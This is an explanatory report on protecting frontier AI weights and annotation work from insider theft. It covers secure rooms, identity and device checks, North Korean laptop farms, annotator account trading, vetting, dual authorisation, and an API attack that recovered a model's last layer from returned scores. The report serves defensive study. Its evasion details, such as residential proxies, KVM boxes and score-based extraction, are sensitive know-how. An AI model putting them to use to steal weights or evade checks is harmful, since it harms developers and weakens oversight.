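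The room is fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling. It may have windows only if a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block light and radio signals. The soundproofing must meet one of the two highest grades in the American rules. At the lower grade, a listener outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Radio shielding surrounds the room, and filtered power stops an attacker from inferring activity from the electricity supply. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera, microphone or video-conferencing equipment, and all machines connect by cable.

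Alarms cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material lies in the open, or fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies.

The draft allows remote offices only if they are also Red Zones, with all the same features. Traffic between these offices and the data centre is encrypted twice, by devices from two different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose it.

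An ordinary home would fail at almost every step because it has windows and Wi-Fi and usually only one person working there. The draft doesn't rule out a room in a house that met every requirement, and the American government has installed secure rooms in the homes of a few senior officials. But the two-person rule alone makes this impractical for an annotator.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would apply one subset of ICD 705 to stop the theft of weights and encryption keys, and another if the developer also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas, but it does not list what either subset contains. Soundproofing, for instance, may matter a good deal for research ideas, which people discuss aloud, but not for weights, which are too large to read aloud.

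The draft's accreditation procedure is weaker than its construction rules. Government officials accredit rooms for intelligence work, but the draft would have a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the company's own rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They are also unsure how to screen non-US citizens, or staff at offices abroad, to an equivalent standard. A developer that hires specialists from many countries would face this problem immediately.

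### NIST's rule for working elsewhere

NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft adds to, sets much looser rules for homes. Its control PE-17 covers "alternate work sites". In the fourth-revision wording, which CSF Tools' *PE-17* reproduces, the control applies to moderate- and high-impact systems but not to low-impact ones. An organisation must use security controls of its own choosing at these sites, assess as far as feasible whether they work, and give employees a way to reach security staff when something goes wrong. The accompanying guidance lists employees' homes as an example and allows different controls for different kinds of site.

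The later wording, in SPARTA's *PE-17*, is slightly stricter. The organisation must first determine and document which sites it allows, and its duty to assess the controls is no longer qualified by "as feasible". But the organisation still chooses the sites and controls. One developer could require a separate room with a lockable door, a computer that the developer manages and an inspection by video call. Another could allow work from home, require only a screen lock, test that the lock works, and arguably meet the requirement.

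A vendor's statement that it complies with PE-17 is therefore worth little until the client has seen what the vendor wrote in the blanks. Assessment is the weak point, because a video inspection shows the room only at one time, after the contractor has had time to tidy it. Still, filling in the blanks forces a vendor to decide whether contractors may work from a café, which many vendors may never have done.

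### Classified work outside secure rooms

Governments have dealt with this problem longer than AI companies have, and they set stricter physical rules for more sensitive material. The United States keeps its most sensitive intelligence in accredited rooms, including temporary ones for travel and military operations. When the pandemic began in 2020, its intelligence agencies mostly had staff come in on shifts, because so much of the work could not be done at home.

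The rules are looser at lower classification levels. The US Defense Department lets people take Secret papers home if an authorised official approves and they have suitable storage, such as an approved safe. For Top Secret papers, only a small number of very senior officials can give permission. The safe replaces part of the building's protection because it secures the papers when nobody is reading them, but it doesn't protect them while they are out and being read.

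Staff can also reach classified networks remotely through the National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, using specially configured commercial laptops and phones that encrypt traffic in two independent layers. The SL5 draft takes its rule about two encryption devices from the same programme. The Defense Department expanded remote classified access during the pandemic, so an organisation with strict security has accepted that some secret text will appear on screens outside its buildings.

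This is only partly a precedent for annotation. Cleared staff have gone through government background investigations and face prison for deliberate leaks. A vendor that recruits a lawyer to annotate within a week has a confidentiality agreement and perhaps a commercial background check, so it has much less protection when that lawyer works remotely.

### Facebook's moderators in 2020

Content moderation is closer to annotation, because in both a vendor's staff read sensitive material on a client's system and judge it. In March 2020 Facebook sent its contract moderators home and announced that they could not do some of their work there for reasons of safety, privacy and law. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told reporters that full-time employees would take over some of the most sensitive categories, including suicide and self-harm.

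In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on about half as many posts about suicide and self-injury as it had in the first, and it attributed the fall to having fewer reviewers available. That autumn, vendors called some moderators back to their offices to handle the worst material, and more than 200 people signed an open letter objecting to the risk of infection.

Facebook's main concerns were the mental health of people who watched disturbing videos alone and relatives who might see the screen, not theft. It sorted the work by content and sent home whatever it could. A developer could sort its tasks the same way, even though its motives differ. Questions about ordinary leases could go to lawyers at home, while the questions for an unreleased safety test stay in a controlled room.

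### A theft from inside a vendor's office

A controlled room helps only if someone enforces its rules. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, used the outsourcing company TaskUs to answer customers' questions, partly from a service centre in Indore, India. Criminals bribed support staff there for customer records, then posed as Coinbase employees to trick those customers into handing over their money. Annotating AI training data in a vendor's office is a similar arrangement, in which modestly paid workers have to read a client's confidential text on a screen.

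Customers sued TaskUs in a New York federal court in May 2025, with Nelson Estrada as lead plaintiff (PacerMonitor, 2025). *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes their amended complaint from that September. The plaintiffs allege that an employee in Indore began stealing records in September 2024 and sometimes took as many as 200 photographs of customer accounts in a day. Her phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers when TaskUs discovered the breach.

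According to the complaint, the buyers paid $200 a picture. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites a source who said TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, so one picture would have earned about a third of a month's pay. Two hundred pictures in a day would have earned $40,000, or about five years' wages. That seems implausible as a regular income, and the buyers may have paid for only some of the pictures, but even a small fraction of it would have been very tempting.

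The office did provide a second person, but the two sides disagree most about how many employees were involved in the theft. The plaintiffs, citing a former employee, allege that colleagues recruited one another and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data and calls the allegations meritless. But it laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore, and the plaintiffs say it did so because it could not tell who was involved.

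Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that the plaintiffs also accuse TaskUs of failing to enforce its own security rules. If staff photographed screens for months as alleged, TaskUs either allowed phones at desks or failed to enforce a ban on them. If it allowed them, the office protected screens from staff no better than a home would have.

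The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase put its cost at $180 million to $400 million. It is unclear how many of the records were taken as photographs. *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a judge had cut some of the claims. Such rulings usually decide which claims may go ahead, not whether the facts are true, so the story about the phone remains an allegation. But TaskUs accepts that two of its people illegally accessed a client's information, which shows that putting workers in a vendor's office does not by itself stop a bribed worker from doing so.

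TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* reports a smaller case, in which Coinbase confirmed that its security team caught a contractor who had improperly opened the records of about 30 customers. Coinbase did not explain how the team caught the contractor. If the team noticed unusual lookups in the logs, then log monitoring, which also works for remote contractors, limited the damage more than the office in Indore had.

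### Four places to work

The table compares a home, a rented desk in a shared office, a vendor's secure room and an accredited facility of the kind described in the SL5 draft. The vendor's room is assumed to have a door with a badge reader, lockers for phones and a supervisor, but no radio shielding.

| Job | Home | Shared office | Vendor's secure room | Accredited facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
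| Keep strangers from the screen | Replaced in part by a closed door, filter and screen lock | Replaced in part by filter and screen lock | Preserved | Preserved |
| Keep phones and cameras out | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Preserved if someone checks | Preserved, with escorts watching |
| Stop theft and tampering | Replaced in part by encryption and device checks | The same, with more strangers nearby | Mostly preserved, though vendor staff can reach the machines | Preserved |
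| Put a second person in the room | Lost for reading, preserved for commands that need two approvals | The same, since bystanders are not supervisors | Preserved, unless the supervisor is bribed too | Preserved, with two vetted people |
| Block eavesdropping | Replaced in part for speech, lost for radio | Mostly lost | Mostly preserved for speech, lost for radio | Preserved |

A shared office is slightly less secure than a home, even though it has a front desk and looks more professional. The people at the next table may work for anyone, and the contractor cannot close a door to keep them out. A vendor that forbids work from home but accepts any rented desk has probably made security worse.

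Of these options, the vendor's room depends most on how well people run it. A locker rule costs little, but somebody has to search bags, including the supervisor's, every day for years. The developer can check that the searches happen by visiting unannounced, if its contract allows that. The accredited facility depends less on one supervisor's honesty, since two vetted people must be present, but it is far too expensive for routine annotation.

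### Whether to insist on the office

The case for requiring on-site work is strongest for access that could let someone copy the weights. Few people need such access, so a developer can feasibly bring them in, and a stolen copy cannot be recalled. Working in a shared room also deters theft in a way that software doesn't, because a colleague may see someone photographing a screen with a phone. An impostor who got the job with a borrowed identity would also have to turn up in person, which may be impossible if he lives in another country.

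A weaker argument for offices is that they make supervision easier. The Coinbase complaint suggests that they can also make it easier for colleagues to recruit one another, so a criminal who has bribed one worker can reach others through that person. Annotators who have never met are harder to recruit this way, although a vendor loses some of that advantage if it puts them all in one chat channel.

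The main drawback of requiring contractors to work in an office is that it excludes many of them. A cardiologist who grades answers for three hours a week will not fly to San Francisco, and may not travel across town. A vendor of Mercor's size could not build offices near most of its experts. A developer that accepts only people who can come in will get fewer specialists, from fewer countries and speaking fewer languages, and its training data may well be worse as a result.

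Outside evaluators' findings are worth more if the evaluators are independent of the developer. An evaluator who must work in the developer's building, on its machines and beside its escort, can still do good work, but the developer may learn what she is testing before she reports it. Travel and vetting also take time, which matters when an evaluation has to finish before a release. A secure room run by a government or another neutral body would help keep evaluators independent, but would probably not reduce the delays.

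Requiring people to work on site seems right for those who can access the weights, but excessive for most people who only read tasks. Contractors can remember text they read in even the most secure room, so the developer gains more by limiting how much each person reads. Some documents fall in between, such as the master grading manual or the full set of questions for an unpublished test, which are short enough to photograph and valuable enough to sell. Only a few people need to see either document in full, so a developer could bring them into a supervised room and let everyone else work on parts of it at home.

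## Checking the person, the device and the place

When a contractor works in a developer's office, her badge and a colleague who recognises her confirm that she is the person the company hired. She also uses one of the company's computers, and she is known to be in the building. A remote login doesn't automatically establish any of this. The server needs separate evidence about the person, the device and the place, because someone else may be using an approved laptop, or the contractor may be logging in from a country the developer hasn't approved.

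### Proving who was hired

Before a company can recognise a contractor at each login, it has to establish who she is, which is called identity proofing. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, break this into steps. First, the company collects enough details, such as a name, birth date and address, to single out one real person. It then checks that her passport or driving licence is genuine and matches official records. Finally, it confirms that the document is hers, usually by comparing a live picture of her face with the photograph. A vendor can do all of this online in a few minutes. NIST's highest level of assurance also requires a supervised session at a site that the checking organisation controls, and few annotators would travel to one.

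A background check looks for problems such as convictions, invented jobs or an entry on a sanctions list. Remote work makes little difference to the check, because the records are the same wherever the contractor works. But the search uses the name the applicant gave, so if he is using an honest American's name, the results will describe that person instead of him.

### North Korean workers on American laptops

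For years, North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of these state-controlled workers. The North Korean government receives an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the revenue they generate. In an earlier notice, the FBI (2025) described contract IT work as a common way for them to enter companies.

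In a laptop farm scheme, a worker abroad applies with an American's stolen identity, and the employer ships a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid accomplice there plugs it in beside other companies' machines. The accomplice may then install remote-access software or attach a KVM (keyboard, video, mouse) device, a small box that sends the laptop's screen image over the internet and relays the worker's keyboard and mouse input. The box registers on the laptop much like an ordinary monitor and keyboard. The worker, who may be in China, can then do the job on a company machine that connects from an American home.

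In April 2026 a federal court sentenced Kejia Wang of New Jersey to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang, also of New Jersey, to nearly eight for helping to run one such scheme. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Accomplices kept hundreds of the companies' computers in their own homes. The scheme earned over $5 million for North Korea, and the two men and four other American accomplices received nearly $700,000.

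In an indictment made public in October 2026, prosecutors in Ohio allege that another scheme earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and about July 2025. Both schemes brought in only $40,000 to $50,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time, as a lot of contract work is. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that in September agents also searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and KVM devices.

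The workers mostly want wages, but they also take data. In early 2024 a member of the Wang scheme opened files belonging to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and stole technical data that was subject to American arms-export controls. The FBI says these workers "almost always" copy data, because most of them have to record their screens to show their superiors their day's work. They record on their own computers, so software on the employer's laptop may not detect it. A false hire who graded answers for a developer would therefore probably record every task he saw, even if North Korea had no interest in AI.

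Nobody knows how common this is. The security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026 and thinks it misses most of them (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*). *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that even a federal agency hired a North Korean IT worker. None of these accounts names a frontier AI developer as a victim, but these workers usually seek remote software work, and contract engineers at AI developers do a lot of it.

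### Annotators' accounts for sale

Sometimes a vendor checks a real person's documents, but somebody else does the work. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, looked at the trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth much more than one registered in Kenya or India.

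A reporter posing as a Spanish resident joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members that traded in such accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who said he obtained ten accounts a day, offered to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. He started the registration through a Spanish internet connection and used the reporter's phone number to receive the confirmation code. The reporter ended the test when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, so it is not known whether the account would have passed that check.

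Another member offered to sell an account for $70. The reporter paid, then paid another $30 for an extra that the seller said he needed, and received only a demand for $50 more. Some sellers in this market are evidently swindlers with no accounts to sell, so their figures deserve little trust.

Account sharing seems better documented than account sales. Under a second false name, the reporters offered 40 percent of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya replied, and some sent pictures of accounts they had used in Canada and Italy. One said his Canadian partner gave him half. At the $35 an hour that one seller advertised, a 40 percent share would be $14 an hour, which may well be more than the same person could earn through an honest account. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the platform catches some of this. Outlier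 told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it watches for suspicious behaviour, but it didn't directly answer whether it can be certain who performs a task.

Most people who share accounts probably want better pay and have no interest in the developer's methods, but account sharing still weakens the developer's security considerably. The person reading the grading instructions has signed no confidentiality agreement, and the vendor's logs record everything that person does under the account holder's name. If a test question leaks, the investigation will lead to the account holder, who may never have seen it.

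States can also use other people's identity documents. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, warns that North Korean workers register on freelance platforms with pictures of such documents.

### Checking again after hiring

A check at hiring cannot detect that an account was passed to someone else a month later. Vendors can repeat the face comparison at login or at random moments during work, and look for signs that several people use one account. The joint alert lists some of these signs, including several accounts using the same identity document, a payment account under a different name, and one account connecting from several internet addresses within a short time.

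Willing accomplices make these checks harder. The FBI reports that North Korean workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through interviews and even give fingerprints or urine samples. A fingerprint taken once shows only that somebody came to give it, but it becomes useful if the company later compares it with the person who is working. Unannounced checks help because the accomplice has to be available all day, which is difficult if he hosts twenty laptops under twenty names. They help less if he hosts one laptop in his own name, and the FBI says laptop farms have been getting smaller and more numerous.

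A vendor could also question contractors about their work. For example, a reviewer might call a lawyer and ask her to explain an answer she submitted the day before. The person who wrote the answer could do this easily, but someone who only appeared on camera for the identity check would struggle. These calls take skilled people's time, so they suit engineers and the most valuable annotation projects better than routine grading.

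The FBI recommends combining many weak signs, an approach it calls "identity in depth", and warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of accusing honest workers. For example, two annotators who live together share an internet address, so a check for shared addresses could flag them both. A ban on names that North Koreans have used may also shut out the people whose identities they stole.

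### A login with a hardware key

Proof that a login comes from an approved device is much stronger. The usual tool is a hardware-bound key, which may be a small USB device or a chip in the laptop. A careful login with a USB key on a managed device works as follows.

1. When the contractor enrols, her key generates two linked numbers. It gives the public one to the server and never releases the private one.
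2. At each login, the server sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the website that asked for it. She touches the key and enters a PIN, and the key signs the challenge and the address with its private number.
4. The server uses the public number to verify the signature, and confirms that the address is its own.
5. The laptop identifies itself in a similar way, with a second private number held in its security chip. Management software reports whether the disk is encrypted, the updates are current and the screen locks itself.
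6. If the report meets the developer's rules, the server opens a session for a limited time, and repeats the device check while it lasts.

A stolen password is useless against this login. A fake website that imitates the real one also fails, because the key signs the fake site's address and the real server rejects the signature. Reusing an old signature fails because each login has a new challenge. The login also makes accounts harder to sell, because the seller has to mail the buyer a USB key or give the buyer remote control of her computer, rather than send a password over WhatsApp.

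Malicious software on the laptop can wait until a contractor has logged in and then use or steal the open session. Short sessions limit the damage. The health report is weaker than the signature, because an intruder with full control of the laptop may be able to falsify it. On some laptops, the security chip can sign a record of the software that loaded at startup. This record is harder to fake and resembles the attestation of AI hardware.

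A laptop farm may pass every step, since the laptop is genuine and healthy and the accomplice can touch the security key. A managed device still makes the scheme harder. The employer can block the remote-control programs that the FBI lists, such as AnyDesk and TeamViewer. It can also flag the identifying codes that common KVM devices send when plugged in, although a careful operator can change those codes.

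### Contractors' own computers

All of this assumes that the developer or vendor controls the laptop, but annotators mostly use their own. The key works equally well on a personal computer, but the device check is less effective there because a website can detect the browser's version and little else. A fuller check requires the contractor to install management software, which may let a vendor see her private programs or erase her files. Ordinary operating systems generally allow only one management system at a time, so a contractor who works for two vendors cannot meet both vendors' requirements on the same computer. A dishonest contractor can also tamper with the software's reports, because she has administrator rights on her own computer.

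NIST's device identification control, IA-3, allows an organisation to include machines it doesn't own and to limit the check to a few types of device if wider use is impractical. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies it only to the AI chips inside weight enclaves.

A developer can send each contractor a managed laptop, which seems reasonable for an engineer with a year's contract but expensive for a cardiologist who works three hours a week. An impostor could also have the laptop sent to an accomplice, who hosts it while the impostor connects remotely. It is cheaper to let contractors use their own computers and, because the state of those computers is unknown, to keep as little as possible on them. The developer can still use the key to check the account, but loses most of its ability to check the machine's health.

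### Why an internet address proves little

Most services estimate a user's location from her internet address, using databases that match ranges of addresses to places. A commercial VPN hides the real address behind one of its own, but platforms know many of those and can block them. A residential proxy is harder to detect because it sends traffic through an ordinary home's connection, so a worker in Nairobi can appear to be in Milan. All the Kenyan annotators AlgorithmWatch interviewed said they could get around location blocks this way.

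In a laptop farm, the laptop really is in Texas, so a location check has no false address to detect. Help Net Security quotes CrowdStrike's view that North Korea needs people in the United States partly to defeat these checks. Measuring the laptop's position more accurately wouldn't help, because the person controlling it could be anywhere. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows only that the laptop is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

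An unexpected location is more informative than an expected one. If a contractor who lives in Ohio logs in from Shenyang, somebody should call her. She may be visiting her parents and have forgotten to mention it. Honest travellers can break the law without meaning to, but they don't hide their location, so a simple address check catches them quite well.

### Rules on personal data

A contractor's location matters legally when her tasks contain real people's data. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It restricts access by people and companies tied to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, biometric identifiers (such as facial images) of more than 1,000, and genomes of more than 100. It still applies if the data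 is encrypted or the names are removed, and viewing the data counts as access.

Suppose a developer pays doctors to grade a model's summaries of 20,000 American patients' records. A foreign doctor who lives mainly in Shanghai is a "covered person" under the rule. The developer may hire her for this work only if it meets federal security requirements, which in practice mean she must not be able to read data that identifies patients. If the work involved a large set of genetic data, the developer could not hire her for it at all. A Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German company is generally outside the rule, which depends mainly on where people live and who employs them. A company breaks the rule if it knew or reasonably should have known the facts, so a developer that never asks where its contractors live takes a considerable risk.

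The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, counts remote access from outside the area as a transfer if the person viewing the data belongs to a separate organisation, even if they only see it on a screen. If a vendor in India reads European users' conversations on a server in Dublin, the developer needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as the EU's standard contract clauses, and has to consider whether Indian law undermines them. The Board does not count it as a transfer when a developer's own employee opens the same conversations on a business trip outside the area, although the developer must still keep them secure. Access by a self-employed annotator outside the area may or may not be a transfer, depending on whether she acts as a separate business or under the developer's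 direct authority.

In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. TikTok appealed. Using a remote desktop does not solve this legal problem, even if every file stays in Dublin. Most invented questions about leases contain no personal data, so neither rule usually applies to them.

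### Export controls and foreign nationals

American export law applies according to nationality as well as place. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". (Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.) A location check cannot detect a deemed export, because the contractor is in the United States.

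The legal status of the US export rule for model weights is unclear. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, but it had not yet published the formal notice, according to Thompson Hine (2025). Another law firm, Pillsbury, later concluded from a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, that the rule remained legally in effect. A developer that sends such weights to an evaluator abroad without a licence may therefore be breaking a rule that the government has said it won't enforce.

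The government can also restrict a single company. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a letter of June 12, 2026, in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A foreign contractor who graded those models would have been unable to do that work for more than two weeks, even if she had proved her identity and location.

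A contractor may also receive controlled information from a model's answers. A Just Security essay gives the example of testing a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, which could reveal such information to whoever runs the test. The essay recommends that developers log the inputs and outputs of internal models, since a record of opened files would not include anything a model writes on demand.

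### The five sensitivity levels of the SL5 draft

A contractor whose identity has been verified may still take a bribe. Thiergart and colleagues try to judge that risk by assigning every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of weights. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

| Level | Vetting | What the person accepts |
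|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, with new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same form, with screening somewhat more often | The same |
| SenL-3 | The same form, with screening more often again | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and referees | Dual authorisation, notice of travel |
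| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire of more than 100 pages that Americans fill in for a security clearance. A company can send it to a contractor anywhere and hold the interviews by video. At the upper levels, ordinary contract arrangements are a bigger obstacle than distance. Limits on second jobs would rule out most annotators, who often work for several vendors at once, and an evaluator who spends three weeks on a test may finish before her referees have replied. The draft allows provisional access while vetting continues, with extra safeguards that it leaves to a separate document.

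The draft acknowledges that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not suffice against the most capable states. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts, and lying to an employer rarely carries the penalties of lying on a government form. In a later wording of the control, SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* lets developers either seek a formal partnership with a government or use the sensitivity levels without one. A partnership would give the strongest assurance but may need new laws. It has become a little more plausible because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the ways American agencies may assist AI companies.

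### Vetting by nationality

A Just Security essay argues that keeping foreign nationals away from the most sensitive assets would drive away the people who make American developers successful. It cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and notes that China actively recruits from the same group. The essay instead recommends screening people's contacts and conduct, such as regular travel, financial ties or continuing contact with a foreign government's agents, with closer checks on those who could do more damage. Most staff would need little more than a check of their immigration status and of sanctions lists.

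Nationality is also a poor predictor of the failures described above. Every impostor in the Wang scheme who used a stolen identity claimed to be American, and both men who went to prison were US nationals. A rule based on passports would have admitted all of them and turned away an honest Chinese researcher.

A government may be able to force someone to steal weights by threatening their relatives at home. Interviewing applicants about their contacts addresses this risk better than checking their passports, but only if they answer truthfully. Californian law can also make screening harder, because it gives applicants a right to see certain reports about them, and an investigator who suspects foreign influence would rather not disclose their notes. In some cases, export law leaves no room for flexibility. Just Security says that American arms-export rules include a policy of denying licences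 for Chinese nationals, and it expects developers to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests while letting them use the models generally.

### What a remote login can establish

Checking a login credential works as well remotely as in an office, because a server can verify that a particular key signed a challenge wherever the key is. Checking a managed laptop works nearly as well, though the organization that owns it cannot see who has opened the case. Background checks also work as well remotely as in an office, but in both settings someone using another person's name can pass them.

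Repeated face checks and calls about the work replace only the office colleague who would recognise a contractor's face. They make impersonation harder, particularly for someone running many false identities, but they are much weaker when the real contractor cooperates with the person who is typing. Location checks are a very weak substitute for controlling entry to an office when a contractor lies about where they are. They are good enough to catch an honest annotator who opens medical records on holiday, and for most annotation work that may be all a developer needs from them.

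A developer can recover more of what the office provided by meeting each engineer once in person. At the meeting, the developer checks the engineer's passport, takes a photograph and hands over the laptop and key. A manager who was there then joins the first few video calls. The joint alert warns that stand-ins now attend meetings in person as well, so the calls matter as much as the meeting. They make impersonation harder because the stand-in must also recognise the manager a month later and discuss the previous day's code, which comes close to doing the job himself.

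## Access rights and remote desktops

After a server has verified the contractor's identity and checked her laptop, it must still limit what her account can do. These limits are equally effective wherever she works. Access rights usually fail because someone granted too many or forgot to revoke them.

### The life of an account

Suppose a developer hires a contract engineer for six weeks to speed up the program that feeds training data to its models. A good account request includes the engineer's name, the project, the systems he needs and the date he will finish. A request for "the same access as the last contractor" is quicker to write, but it gives him every right that contractor accumulated.

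The person responsible for the data should approve the request, because the manager who wants the program fixed has a reason to grant too much access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which describes common practices among the large AI developers in this industry body, recommends dividing duties so that nobody can carry out an operation with broad impact alone. A vendor can vouch for an engineer it supplies, but only the AI developer knows what each access right would expose.

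The same brief recommends least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access the work requires. The engineer may need to read the data loader's source code, propose changes to it and test them on a small sample. He doesn't need the full training set or permission to deploy his own changes. If he needs to read a live system's logs one afternoon, an administrator can grant him access for two hours. Rights can also be too narrow. An engineer who waits a day for every file will probably borrow a colleague's login, and the logs will then attribute his actions to that colleague.

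Accounts, passwords and keys should all expire automatically. In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accidentally published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked keys, had warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. A key that expired after a day and opened only one model would have exposed that model for a day at most.

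Automatic account expiry matters more for contractors than for employees because contractors leave more often. A vendor with 1,000 annotators who each stay three months has 4,000 departures a year. If its staff forget to close 2 percent of the accounts, 80 former annotators a year keep a working login. If every account instead closes after 30 days unless a manager renews it, a forgotten account stays open for about 15 days on average after the annotator leaves, so only three or four are open at any time.

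An administrator who removes a contractor from an access list must also end any open sessions, because many services issue a signed token at login and accept it until it expires. The administrator must also cancel any keys the contractor created and change any passwords the contractor shared with others. Block, the payments company, disclosed in 2022 that a former employee had downloaded customer reports after leaving. The employee's job had involved these reports, so the access was probably reasonable until the last day. Block had to contact about 8.2 million current and former customers.

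### Two people for actions on weights

Least privilege cannot stop people from misusing rights they need, so a developer can add dual authorisation for the most dangerous ones. For example, an engineer who wants to copy weights to a new cluster submits the exact command, a second person reads and signs it, and the server runs only that command.

NIST's dual-authorisation control, AC-3(2), lets each organisation choose which actions need approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations involving the most capable models or the encryption keys protecting them. Their SL5 draft requires at least one of the two people to be a custodian, someone at the most closely vetted of its five sensitivity levels. So two contractors could not approve a copy on their own unless one of them had passed that vetting.

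The draft allows two ways to enforce the rule. One is approval software that acts only after it has both signatures. This is easy to set up, but the software's administrator may be able to forge an approval. The other is to split the key that decrypts the weights, so that nobody has all of it.

A straight line can show how splitting a key works. Suppose the key is the number 7. A program picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives three custodians the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two custodians can together work out the slope and follow the line back to 7 at x = 0. A custodian alone has only one point, and lines through that point can lead to any key. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one point gives no information about the key. The machine that joins the pieces briefly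 holds the whole key, so it also needs strong protection.

Both methods depend on the second person paying attention. If one in twenty approvers signs requests without checking them, a dishonest engineer who can choose his approver will soon find out which one. If the software picks an approver at random, he has a 5 percent chance of getting that person, and a refusal may draw attention to him. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

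Even a careful approver can be shown false information. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to sign the transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed the transfer, so it displayed a routine payment. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Approvers who work from home on their own computers are vulnerable to the same attack. A separate device that displays the command before signing it would help considerably.

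NIST warns about requiring two people for an action when a delay could endanger the public. Copying weights is almost never that urgent, but shutting down a misbehaving system may be. It therefore seems sensible to require two people to copy a model but only one to shut it down.

### Working with a model without copying it

RAND's 2024 study recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and using narrow interfaces that prevent copying. The interfaces matter most for contractors, who can do nearly all of their work through them.

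The simplest interface takes a prompt and returns text, but even this can leak part of the weights if it returns too much. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. This layer is a large table of weights, which the model multiplies by a list of internal numbers to produce a score for every word or word fragment it knows. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all derive from a few thousand internal numbers. OpenAI's interface let users see some scores and adjust others. By collecting enough scores, the researchers worked out how many internal numbers there were and then reconstructed the table, apart from a choice of coordinates. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards. The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody has shown that the method extends to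 the rest, but an annotator's page doesn't need to display scores.

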